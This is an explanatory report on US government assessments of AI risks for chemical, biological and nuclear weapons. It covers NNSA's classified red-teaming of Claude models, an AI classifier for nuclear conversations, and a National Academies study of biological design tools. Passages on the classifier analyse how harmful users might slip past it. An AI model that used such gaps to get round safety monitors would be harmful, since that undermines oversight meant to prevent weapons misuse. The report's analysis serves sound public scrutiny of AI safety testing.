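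CESER found that AI could improve nearly every aspect of the energy sector, and identified ten broad kinds of use, including predicting when equipment needs maintenance. It also described four kinds of risk: AI systems might fail by accident, attackers might target them, someone might tamper with the software that goes into them, or attackers might use AI themselves. The last is closest to the subject of the Homeland Security report, but it concerns damage to the energy system rather than the making of weapons. The office also planned to examine whether attackers could use AI to exploit public data about energy companies, which resembles Homeland Security's concern about public data in biology.

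DOE described the document as a summary of an "interim assessment" that CESER had developed with partners in the energy sector. This was almost certainly the assessment required by a separate part of the order, which gave DOE and other agencies responsible for critical infrastructure 90 days to report to Homeland Security on AI risks in their sectors. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed all 17 of these assessments. GAO did not identify the sectors behind particular findings, citing the "potential sensitivity" of the information. Neither GAO nor DOE called the assessments classified, but there is no sign that the energy assessment was made public in full.

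The public may not have missed much in what was held back. GAO found that all 17 assessments identified uses of AI, but only one estimated how likely an event was, and none measured the level of risk by combining likelihood with the amount of harm. The full energy assessment therefore can't have included that combined measure either. The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short and that little data was available. GAO also blamed incomplete guidance from Homeland Security.

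The Energy Department published several other documents that day, MeriTalk reported, including one from its national laboratories that covers nuclear energy, the grid and new materials. None was about weapons. CESER and Lawrence Livermore have continued to work together on infrastructure, and in July 2026 they announced Stormbreaker, a facility for testing language models and AI agents in power systems (DOE, *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026).

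The table lists the main documents discussed here.

| Document | Author | Subject | Date | Public? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security report | CWMD office | AI and CBRN threats, mainly chemical and biological | Finished in late April 2024 | Yes, since June 21 or 24, 2024 | MeriTalk; Bloomberg Government |
| Fact sheet | Homeland Security | Excerpts from the Homeland Security report | April 29, 2024 | Yes | DHS press release; MeriTalk |
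| Energy Department report | Energy Department | AI and nuclear threats | In progress in May 2024 | No, classified | Callahan and a department spokesperson, in FedScoop |
| Energy infrastructure summary | CESER, with Lawrence Livermore | Benefits and risks of AI in the energy sector | April 29, 2024 | Yes | DOE announcement |
| Interim energy assessment | CESER, with Lawrence Livermore | The fuller work behind the energy infrastructure summary | Probably January 2024 | Apparently only in summary | DOE announcement; GAO review |
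| Critical infrastructure guidelines | Homeland Security, led by CISA | Protecting infrastructure from AI risks | April 29, 2024 | Yes | DHS press release |
| National security memorandum on AI | White House | Military and intelligence uses of AI | October 2024 | Yes, except for a classified annex | Text of the memorandum, from the White House |

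## What is known of the Energy Department's classified nuclear report?

The Energy Department was working on a classified report about AI and nuclear threats in the spring of 2024, and apparently still was that summer. The officials who mentioned it did not say what the department had found, who had ordered the report or when it would be finished. More is publicly known about related work, especially the tests that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, has run on Anthropic's AI models.

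### What officials disclosed

Most of the public evidence comes from Callahan, an official of another department, who told FedScoop in May 2024 that the Energy Department "was asked to do a parallel report on nuclear threats specifically". She did not say who had asked, and Section 4.4 of Biden's order contains no such request. White House staff may have made the request separately, or the agencies may have divided the subject between them while Homeland Security was consulting the Energy Secretary.

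An Energy Department spokesperson confirmed to FedScoop that the work was "ongoing". By then the White House had announced that agencies had finished all their 180-day tasks, so the nuclear report was evidently not one of those tasks.

After Homeland Security published its own report in June, Callahan told GZERO Media that the Energy Department "is doing a separate classified report". Her use of the present tense suggests the work was unfinished, though it was another department's project and she may not have followed it closely. None of these statements establishes whether the Energy Department ever completed the report, sent it to the president or briefed Congress on it.

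Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 did not necessarily end work on the report, because section 4.4 had never required it. NNSA was still working on nuclear risks from AI that August, so the department presumably still had a use for a written assessment. Officials seem more likely to have finished the report, or merged it into other classified work, than to have abandoned it. This is a guess, and the public statements are consistent with all three outcomes.

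Anyone can request the report under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts classified information and information protected by certain other laws, including the Atomic Energy Act. A request might still produce a title, a date or a heavily censored copy. Even a date would show that the department had finished the report.

### Why a model's answer can be a nuclear secret

Restricted Data is secret by law, even when a chatbot produces it. For most of the law's history, the people likely to produce such data were weapons scientists, who knew the rules, but a chatbot's users may not realize that the law covers what they are reading.

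A model might produce Restricted Data by repeating secret information that had leaked onto the internet, since a leak does not declassify anything. It might also combine facts that are harmless separately. Callahan raised this possibility with FedScoop, describing "newly visible information" that AI could distill "as a mosaic". She was talking about sensitive information in general, but the problem is more serious in the nuclear field, where the combination could be classified even if every piece of it was public.

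In 2024, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski proposed a version of the *Department of Energy AI Act* that would have required the Energy Secretary to categorize AI risks. The first risk it listed was the ability of AI "to generate information at a given classification level", and the second was its ability to help generate nuclear weapons information. The bill did not become law.

These rules make it hard for a company to test its own model. Someone has to check the model's answers, but the people who know the facts about weapon design hold security clearances and cannot share those facts with colleagues who don't. A physicist without a clearance could judge whether an answer was plausible, but not whether it matched a real design. The company also has no authority to rule that an answer is not Restricted Data. If its staff wrote a good set of test questions with correct answers, they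 might create a classified document on an ordinary office computer. Anthropic has acknowledged that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes it hard for a private company to evaluate nuclear risks alone.

*AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, observes that AI developers have discussed nuclear weapons less than biological or chemical ones. It suggests that they may think progress requires nuclear expertise and access to classified information. That perceived difficulty may have discouraged companies from looking into nuclear risks.

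There is also a more comforting explanation. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), physical barriers and mature security systems "substantially mitigate" AI's risks to nuclear materials and facilities, which is not true of biology or cybersecurity. The Forum is an industry body whose members build the models, so it has an interest in saying this, but the argument is good because a chatbot can't supply plutonium. The barriers offer less protection against a government that already has the material and lacks only some of the knowledge, and the Forum considers it essential to assess the risks in advance.

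The closed networks that Callahan mentioned are another barrier, and they have also made it harder for NNSA's own laboratories to work together. On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced the first cloud system authorized across its whole enterprise to process Secret/Restricted Data, meaning Restricted Data classified at the Secret level. It built the system with Amazon Web Services to connect its laboratories, plants and other sites.

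NNSA will also use the new cloud for its first projects under the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to science. Some AI systems may therefore soon work with Restricted Data on purpose. This differs from a public chatbot producing such data by accident, but it gives the department another reason to find out how reliably models can be prevented from disclosing secrets.

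### The department's testing tools

The White House announced in 2024 that the Energy Department had finished the testing tools required by section 4.1(b) and used them on AI models, but it did not name the models or explain how the tools worked. The October 2024 national security memorandum put NNSA in charge of testing frontier models, the most advanced ones, for nuclear and radiological risk on behalf of the whole government, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). The department was only to help coordinate the government's assessments of chemical and biological threats. The Department of Energy's *AI* page on national security describes the same division of responsibilities. Because NNSA's testing includes radiological risks, Callahan was perhaps right that the classified report would cover them too.

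The Manchin and Murkowski bill would have required the department to report to Congress each year on the progress, findings and spending of its AI programs, including a program to evaluate and reduce AI risks. Parts of the reports could still have been classified, but members of Congress would have had a regular occasion to ask what the tests had found.

### NNSA's tests of Claude

The best public information on NNSA's testing comes from the AI company Anthropic. In November 2024, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* disclosed that NNSA had been red-teaming the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model since April. Anthropic later said its formal partnership with NNSA began in February 2024. Most likely, the two signed an agreement in February and testing began two months later.

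The tests were therefore under way in May, when the department told FedScoop that it was still working on its nuclear report. The department probably considered the tests when writing the report, but no official has publicly linked them to it.

In an ordinary red-teaming exercise, outside experts send questions to a model on the company's servers. This would not work for NNSA, because its experts' questions and the model's answers might reveal secrets. So Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and NNSA staff questioned it in a top secret environment. Anthropic told Axios that it believed no frontier model had been in such an environment before.

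The NNSA staff looked for ways people could misuse the model, for example to develop weapons. They could judge its answers against classified knowledge that Anthropic's employees lacked. They could not give Anthropic a list of the bad answers, because the list might itself be classified. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes its tests of that 2025 model, that NNSA gives it "only high-level metrics and guidance". The company might therefore learn that a new model was more worrying than the last without learning which answers had worried the testers.

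Axios reported that the pilot program would run until February 2025 and let NNSA test a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been available to customers since June 2024. Claude 3 Sonnet was also already on sale when its testing began. The tests seem to have informed later safeguards, but they could not have prevented either model's release, which limits their value as a precaution. However, a first attempt at classified testing was bound to be slow.

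Wendin Smith, who led NNSA's work on counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios there was "a national security imperative" in testing whether AI could produce nuclear or radiological risks. Neither she nor Anthropic disclosed any results. Anthropic said it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests.

Anthropic published much more about biological risks. For the same Claude Opus 4 system card, it gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Average scores were 25 percent for those with only basic internet resources and 63 percent for those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Anthropic reported this as an uplift of 2.53 times, and had decided beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable. With these details,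 critics can object that the groups were small or the limit too generous. On nuclear and radiological risks, the company ran no evaluations of its own and did not publish NNSA's, so critics have no comparable details to assess.

### The nuclear classifier

On August 21, 2025, Anthropic announced that the partnership had produced a safeguard as well as assessments. The company had worked with NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or benign. Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary testing.

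NNSA could not show Anthropic classified information, and Anthropic did not want to show NNSA its customers' conversations. Anthropic said working around these restrictions was harder than the technical work and the hardest part of the project. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish talk of weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into a classifier.

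They then needed conversations to test it on, so they used NNSA's example prompts to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier in response and repeated the process.

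The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Axios first reported in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) that the system had wrongly flagged 5.2 percent of benign conversations, then corrected the story to say that it had missed 5.2 percent of harmful ones, which is a more worrying error for a safeguard against nuclear weapons.

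Anthropic's announcement does not give the mix of harmful and benign prompts, but the published percentages allow an estimate. If all the errors were missed harmful prompts, and these made up 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 percent of the whole set, then about 73 percent of the set was harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). A set of 300 would then contain about 219 harmful prompts and 81 benign ones, and the classifier would have missed 11 of the harmful ones.

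This mix makes the 96 percent figure a poor guide to everyday performance. A system that flagged every prompt would have scored 73 percent on this test. Real users almost never ask for help with a nuclear weapon, so a system that flagged nothing would be more than 99 percent accurate on real conversations while catching no harmful ones. The important measures in practice are how many harmful conversations the classifier misses and how many innocent ones it flags.

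The test included too few benign prompts to show much about false alarms. A system that makes no mistakes on about 80 such prompts could still have an error rate of nearly 4 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). If a million students and engineers discussed nuclear subjects with Claude, even a 1 percent error rate would produce 10,000 false alarms. Anthropic nevertheless took the result as a sign that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

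The classifier soon produced false alarms in real use. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. This arrangement seems sensible, since a false alarm does little harm if another check catches it. Anthropic did not publish how often such alarms occurred.

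It is harder to know how many harmful conversations get past the classifier. Anthropic described the artificial prompts as "clear examples" of harmful and benign exchanges, but a competent spy would try to pass as a graduate student. The company also did not say whether its final test used new prompts or ones it had already used to adjust the system. Reusing prompts would have made the score look better. NNSA could share only some of what it knows, so the list of warning signs may not cover a question that is alarming only to someone who knows a particular secret.

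Outside the test, Anthropic's red-teamers sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and the classifier identified them as potentially harmful. That is encouraging because nobody had written those prompts to suit the classifier. But Anthropic did not say how many prompts there were, and its employees do not try as hard to avoid detection as a real weapons program would. In August 2025, the classifier was also still experimental and monitored only part of Claude's traffic.

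None of these figures measures how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons. The classifier looks for worrying conversations, whether or not the model's answers would be useful, so a model that knew nothing about weapons could get the same score as one that knew a great deal. NNSA's red-teaming examined what Claude knows, but those results are unpublished.

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. They would probably need the agency's help, since the list of warning signs depended on its experts. The approach also does not cover models that people download and run themselves. The public may not hear much about any further progress. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page warns that publications on AI and the creation of nuclear threats may carry "significant information and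 attention hazards", meaning they could spread dangerous knowledge or attract people who might misuse it. The group therefore releases material only after experts have reviewed it.

### The partnership in 2026

A political dispute then put the partnership in doubt. In March, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that Trump had told federal agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. The company had refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions, and wanted assurances about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. The statement did not mention the nuclear tests or the classifier.

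The classifier runs on Anthropic's systems, so the company could presumably keep using it without the government. Updating it would be harder, because the warning signs came from NNSA's work with particular versions of Claude, and users may ask newer models different questions or get more capable answers. Officials could also have treated testing a company's model for dangers differently from relying on it for government work, but Salem's report does not indicate whether they did.

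Anthropic's publications from later in the year do not resolve the matter. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, has a long section on chemical and biological risks but none on nuclear ones. In a brief passage on external testing, the company thanks unnamed outside groups, "including government organizations", for evaluating the model in areas that include CBRN, and NNSA could have been among them.

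Anthropic had also narrowed its weapons thresholds. In 2025, it assessed Claude Opus 4 against a threshold for help with any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Its weapons thresholds for Claude Mythos Preview cover only chemical and biological weapons, as do those it used later in 2026 for Claude Mythos 5.1. The company may have made the change because it considers biology the greater danger, or because it saw little point in a public threshold for a risk that only the government can measure.

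## What did the National Academies find in the open study the order required?

In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (March 2025), a National Academies committee concluded that no available AI tool trained on biological data could design a completely new virus, and that such tools were of limited use for making an existing virus more dangerous. The tools could already design toxins, but the committee expected any harm from those to stay local. Six months later, other researchers announced that they had used AI to write the genomes of working viruses. Those viruses infect only bacteria, but they were an early test of the committee's firmest conclusion, that AI tools could not design a completely new virus.

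### Who wrote the study, and from what evidence

The Defense Department commissioned the study, as Biden's order required, and shared the cost with the National Academy of Sciences. Trump revoked the order about seven weeks before the study appeared. The revocation probably came too late to affect the study, because the committee had held its last public meeting in October 2024.

The committee had twelve members. Its co-chairs were Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, and Lynda Stuart of the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design. Others came from Johns Hopkins, Columbia, Microsoft, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and an Energy Department genome center. Some members worked for organizations that build or use the tools they were judging. These members knew where the tools fail but also had some reason to resist restricting them. Members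 served as individuals, and nine outside reviewers commented on a draft.

The committee read the published research and heard from outside experts, including John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures with AI, and Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher. It also commissioned a survey of the field, *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design* (Hie, 2025). The committee ran no experiments and found "a distinct lack of empirical data" on the biosecurity risks of biological AI tools, because most earlier studies had tested chatbots.

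Committee members saw no classified information. They described their work as an assessment of what the technology can do, not of who might want to use it.

The National Academies gave the committee a narrower task than Biden's order had described. The committee was to study biological design tools, the data behind them, and threats that could spread from person to person on the scale of an epidemic. It also chose to look at smaller threats, such as toxins. It left out general chatbots, except as possible assistants for people using biological tools, but included language models trained or adapted specifically on biological data.

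### How the committee judged capability

The committee asked how much AI adds to what biologists can already do, and called the difference ΔAI ("delta AI"). It looked for that difference at each stage of the cycle biological engineers usually follow. The engineers start with an idea, design something on a computer, build it in a laboratory, test whether it works, and use what they learn to improve the next design.

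AI helps most with ideas and design. The National Academies committee noted that in drug discovery, it can propose thousands of candidate molecules in days, which would probably take researchers years. AI can also find patterns in test results. It helps less with building and testing. Automated laboratories can speed up both, but most handle only one kind of work, cost a lot and still need many people to run them.

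Splitting the work up like this guards against the common mistake of assuming that a big improvement at one stage makes the whole project much easier. If a project takes one month to design and eleven months to build and test, AI that made the design instant would shorten it by only a month.

But the stages are connected. The committee wrote that the physical bottleneck "is not affected by the capabilities of AI biological models", but it also found that these models can pick out the most promising designs, which reduces the rounds of laboratory testing needed. The second statement seems right, and it makes the first too strong, because AI can reduce the amount of laboratory work even though it can't do that work itself.

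Despite the mathematical symbol, the committee never put a number on ΔAI. Its findings are expert judgments, like those in the Homeland Security report.

The committee also did not attempt a full risk assessment, concentrating instead on the technology. For a full assessment, it pointed to a framework the National Academies published in 2018, which considers how usable a technology is, how well the product would work as a weapon, what skills and resources an attacker would need, and how far defenders could limit the harm.

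### What the tools could and could not do

The committee applied this method to three tasks of increasing difficulty.

The study found that existing AI tools could design toxins and redesign known ones. A redesigned toxin might get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, but somebody would still have to make it and check that it worked. The committee expected the harm to be local because a toxin does not reproduce or spread from one victim to another.

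It was less clear whether AI tools could help modify an existing virus or bacterium to make it more harmful. The committee thought some tools "may be capable" of predicting very specific features connected with virulence (how severe a disease a pathogen causes). But virulence usually depends on many genes acting together, the infected person's biology and evolutionary pressures, and the models captured little of this.

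The committee found that no available tool could design a new virus from scratch, and that no dataset suitable for training such a tool was known to exist. It thought this capability would add the most to the risk of a pandemic.

The committee blamed a shortage of data and knowledge for most of these limits. It drew a comparison with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold's developers could train it on about 200,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Scientists can also measure a protein's shape directly. No comparable collection records how dangerous or contagious different viruses are. According to the committee, scientists had deposited more than 15 million genomes of the virus that causes COVID-19 in one database but had measured the relevant traits for only a small fraction of them.

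It also gave an example from medicine. Researchers who adapt harmless viruses to deliver gene therapies have unusually good data, but they still need repeated rounds of laboratory work to find versions that do what they want. If specialists with good data and legal access to laboratories can't succeed on the first try, an attacker probably can't either.

The committee was less convincing when it used chaos theory to suggest that viral evolution might stay unpredictable even with the best AI and the fastest computers, because tiny initial differences can lead to very different results. Weather is also chaotic, yet forecasts are still useful for several days. The argument supports doubt about long-range prediction, but it doesn't show that a designed virus would fail.

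### Which data and capabilities to watch

The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy to the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute instead of trying to predict how long the limits would last. Under this strategy, a specified development triggers a specified check. For instance, if researchers establish clear links between the genetic sequences of viruses and their virulence, then the government should test whether AI models can predict or design virulence. The other dataset on the committee's list would connect the family trees of viruses with records of how outbreaks spread, which could help a model learn what makes a virus contagious.

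The committee applied the same reasoning to its list of models to watch for. If a model could work out from genetic data how pathogens cause disease, officials should look for attempts to make existing pathogens more dangerous. If a model could "predictably generate" a new virus able to reproduce, they should assess the risk of someone using it to develop a weapon. The committee also wanted the government to monitor AI-driven laboratories and any design tools that greatly reduce the need for laboratory testing.

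Good biological datasets take a long time to assemble, so monitoring them may give warning before a capability arrives. Monitoring also lets research continue until there is a specific reason for concern, which is why a University of Virginia commentary, *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), called the recommendation pragmatic.

There are two weaknesses, though. The committee called for thresholds for action but did not set any, so officials would have to decide how accurate a prediction must be before they act. Private companies also don't have to deposit their data in national repositories, as the committee noted, so an official who watched only public databases could miss an important dataset.

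The committee opposed withholding large amounts of biological data from AI developers. It argued that nobody can tell in advance which data points would give a model a dangerous ability, because it is hard to trace a prediction back to particular features of the training data. Excluding whole categories of data, the main alternative, would also damage models meant for vaccines and treatments. The committee therefore urged federal agencies to treat biological databases as strategic assets and to build more of them, with reliable records of where the data came from.

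This is close to the opposite of Homeland Security's proposal to keep selected sensitive data out of training sets. That proposal depends on criteria that may be impossible to write, but the committee's approach would have the government help build the kinds of datasets it was also supposed to monitor for danger.

### AI for defense

The committee gave as much attention to protection as to misuse. It described AI systems that scan news and other sources for unusual illnesses, one of which picked up an early cluster of pneumonia cases in China that turned out to be COVID-19. In 2020, scientists took six weeks after the release of the virus's genome to publish the structure of its spike protein, the main target for vaccines. The committee estimated that AI could now predict a similar structure in hours.

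That alone would save only about six weeks, and the first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach emergency authorization. The savings could be larger with an unfamiliar virus. The 2020 vaccines relied on years of earlier laboratory work on a related coronavirus, and AI might now do some of the equivalent work quickly, though trials and manufacturing would still take time.

A better argument for optimism is that defenders often have the easier job. An antibody is a single protein and much simpler to make than a working virus, so a good design helps someone making a treatment more than someone trying to cause a pandemic. Defenders do not have this advantage against toxins, many of which are also single proteins.

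The committee recommended that agencies keep funding research on infectious diseases, build surveillance networks with health agencies abroad, and pay for AI tools that help design vaccines and treatments. It also wanted a standing partnership with industry that could start work quickly in an emergency. The partnership would be modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the federal program that sped up COVID-19 vaccines.

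The report recommended more research on DNA screening, since AI can produce sequences unlike the known dangerous ones. Tabletop machines that make DNA could also let some users avoid commercial suppliers. But strict controls can block legitimate research. Vaccine researchers working on mpox told the committee they had waited several weeks for access to the newest version of AlphaFold, because its developers had planned to prevent its use on certain viruses.

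### How it compares with the Homeland Security report

The Homeland Security report covered chatbots and chemical weapons as well as biological design tools, so the two studies mostly address different questions. The National Academies committee acknowledged that someone could use many existing dangerous pathogens without engineering them further. Its remit did not include whether a chatbot could help an amateur obtain and grow one, so its finding on new viruses is not proof that chatbots are safe.

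The committee also commented briefly on chatbots. It dismissed a 2023 exercise in which students asked chatbots about creating a pathogen, reasonably objecting that the students' detailed questions may have contained the answers. Citing work from 2024, it wrote that language models at the time "cannot reason well", though it added that their reasoning was improving. That assessment is now out of date, as such models have since become far more capable.

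The committee's reasoning is much easier to check than that of Homeland Security's office. The public does not know who told the office what, but the committee named its speakers and cited a published source for most of its technical claims, so a biologist who disagrees can identify the step that seems wrong. But the committee held some closed sessions, and the reviewers' comments remain confidential. It also couldn't consider any secret research, which Homeland Security officials might have known about.

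The committee was less alarmed. The headline of the Academies' news release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), begins with the benefits. The committee also considered deliberate attacks alongside natural outbreaks, and suggested that nature might be the source of many more threats than laboratories are. One member wrote in the newsletter The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian" as people claimed.

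The difference is smaller than it looks, because Homeland Security's Callahan also thought making a weapon remained hard. She guessed when AI might change that, while the committee gave no date.

### Do the committee's limits still hold?

The most direct challenge came from researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization. They used two AI models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They released a first version of the work in September 2025 and published it in the journal *Science* in August 2026. One of the researchers, Brian Hie, had written the committee's survey of the field.

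According to Kovac, in *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, the models were trained on the genomes of more than two million bacteriophages, and the researchers gave them a well-known one as a template. Of nearly 300 designs, 16 worked. They killed *E. coli*, including strains that had become resistant to the template virus, so they might help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

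Taken literally, the committee's statement that no tool can design a new virus is therefore out of date. But the committee meant design without an existing example to work from, and the new viruses are more than 90 percent similar to existing ones, as Pappas notes in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* They are also harmless to people. The committee's formal conclusion was about agents that could cause an epidemic or pandemic, so the bacteriophage work does not contradict it.

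The experiment weakens one of the committee's reasons. The committee had doubted that genetic sequences alone would be enough to train such a model, and thought it would also need data connecting sequences with traits. For a simple virus that only has to function, a large collection of genomes apparently provided much of what the model needed. Predicting how a virus would behave in people is much harder, and the shortage of data probably still matters there.

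The results supported the committee's point about laboratory work. About 95 percent of the designs failed, and the researchers had to test them to find the ones that worked. Testing viruses that attack bacteria is also far safer and simpler than testing viruses that attack people.

The finding on toxins has since gained support. Pappas reports that in 2025 Microsoft found that AI-generated sequences for toxic proteins could pass suppliers' screening, and that software patches followed to reduce the weakness. NIST has also warned that current screening might miss dangerous AI-designed sequences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*.

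The bacteriophage researchers left viruses that infect plants and animals out of their training data and still got useful results, so excluding a large category of data doesn't always ruin a model. But the same exclusion would be a poor choice for a model meant to design human vaccines. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins, whom Kovac quotes, called the precaution commendable but said that further training could partly undo it. They considered it an open question how easily and how completely this could be done. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham, and his colleagues have proposed a compromise in which most biological data stay open and only the most sensitive kinds require special access.

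The committee's decision to leave out chatbots looks like a more serious omission now. If a general-purpose agent can operate a specialist tool, a study of the tool alone will underestimate what its user can do. *From capability uplift to capability governance*, a later paper on AI and biosecurity, argues that the frontier has moved from separate design tools to systems that combine models, AI agents and automated laboratories. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reported in spring 2026 that biological tools had made "steady, incremental progress" and that AI coding agents were making computational biology easier to enter.

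Scientists are using general models for sensitive work. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Two involved research on making dangerous viruses more potent. Anthropic did not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. The Congressional Research Service adds that the users were working scientists and that the company did not claim they meant harm.

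Security experts have become more worried. Bettelheim and Owens also cite a survey of more than 100 of them, in which 70 percent thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will within two to three years. The survey measured opinion and covered all kinds of AI, so it does not refute the committee's narrower findings.

The biggest uncertainty is how much warning there would be. The bacteriophage work comes close to meeting the committee's trigger, a model that can predictably generate a new virus able to reproduce, though a success rate of about 5 percent may not count as predictable. Allison Berke of RAND, a research organization, told Pappas that researchers do not know how training data translate into capability, or whether the first signs of an ability to design viruses would come a year or six months before the full ability. If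 it is six months, a government that waited for the trigger before planning its response would have very little time.

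## What became of the recommendations after the order was revoked?

By late 2026, the Trump administration had revived several ideas that resemble recommendations in the Homeland Security report, but no official is known to have credited the report for any of them. The most successful measure, screening DNA orders, came from Biden's order itself. The office that wrote the report and the advisory board it had wanted to use for sharing information no longer exist.

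### What the revocation undid

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Its opening lines criticize diversity programs and border policy, not AI. Biden's AI order was one of many it revoked, so the revocation was probably not a judgment on the Homeland Security report or the risks it described.

Once the order was revoked, agencies no longer had to finish or repeat any task Biden had assigned in it, and companies no longer had to report on powerful models under section 4.2. The Defense Production Act, the legal basis for that section, remained in force, so a later president could use it again. According to an unofficial summary by LegisTrack, Trump also gave his national security adviser 45 days to review existing national security memoranda for possible withdrawal. That review would have covered the October 2024 memorandum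 on AI.

Some measures connected to Biden's order remained in effect after it was revoked. The order had amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. In a letter published in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-28*, Trump told Congress that he had revoked Biden's order but that the emergency remained in effect. The 2024 rules on DNA screening, which Biden's order had called for, also survived the revocation. The government's page on those rules, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, attributes the plan to revise or replace them to a separate order that Trump signed in May 2025.

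The Homeland Security report was only advice and had no legal force, so officials could still act on it after January 2025 under any other powers they had. But many of its proposals needed several agencies to cooperate, and the CWMD office could no longer cite a presidential order when it asked other agencies for help.

### The recommendations in late 2026

The table gives the status of the main proposals. All but the first come from the Homeland Security report.

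| Proposal | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA and RNA orders (a duty in Biden's order) | Adopted, then replaced by a stricter version | 2024 framework; November 2026 policy |
| Government standards for testing AI models | Revived in another form | AI Action Plan of July 2025 |
| Customer checks for databases, design tools and remote laboratories | Revived only for DNA suppliers and synthesis machines | November 2026 policy |
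| Safeguards where a digital design becomes a physical agent | Revived in another form | July 2026 policy on high-risk research |
| Limits on sensitive biological data | Apparently dropped | AI Action Plan; continuing calls for limits in August 2026 |
| Graded release of model code and weights | Apparently dropped | AI Action Plan |
| Information sharing through the AI Safety and Security Board | Dropped | Homeland Security notice of March 2025 |
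| Safe harbor for people who report problems | Unknown | None |
| Common classification guidance | Unknown | None |

### Screening DNA orders

Federal advice on screening began in 2010 as a voluntary "best practice", according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Biden's order made screening a condition of federal research funding, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) set out the details in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). OSTP released it on April 29, 2024, the same day Homeland Security issued its fact sheet. The Homeland Security report had only just reached the president, so it is very unlikely to have prompted the framework.

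On May 5, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote that Trump's order renewed the funding condition in Biden's (Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*), while *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* describes the requirements as "countermanded". Both descriptions are defensible, because Trump kept the goal but put the existing rules in doubt before there were new ones to replace them.

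America's AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 statement of its AI priorities, went further. As Hopkins summarizes it, the Plan called for every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both sequences and customers, and for enforcement instead of voluntary promises. It also asked OSTP to help suppliers share data about suspicious customers. Suppliers currently cannot tell whether an order is part of a larger pattern across several companies.

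The 90 days ran out on August 3, 2025, without a new framework. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. The other signatories included leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA and would themselves face the regulation, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Later that month, Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to OSTP that more than 400 days had passed since Trump's order and that it was unclear whether a new framework existed (Office of Senator Ossoff (2026)).

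The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the tabletop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. The policy takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027.

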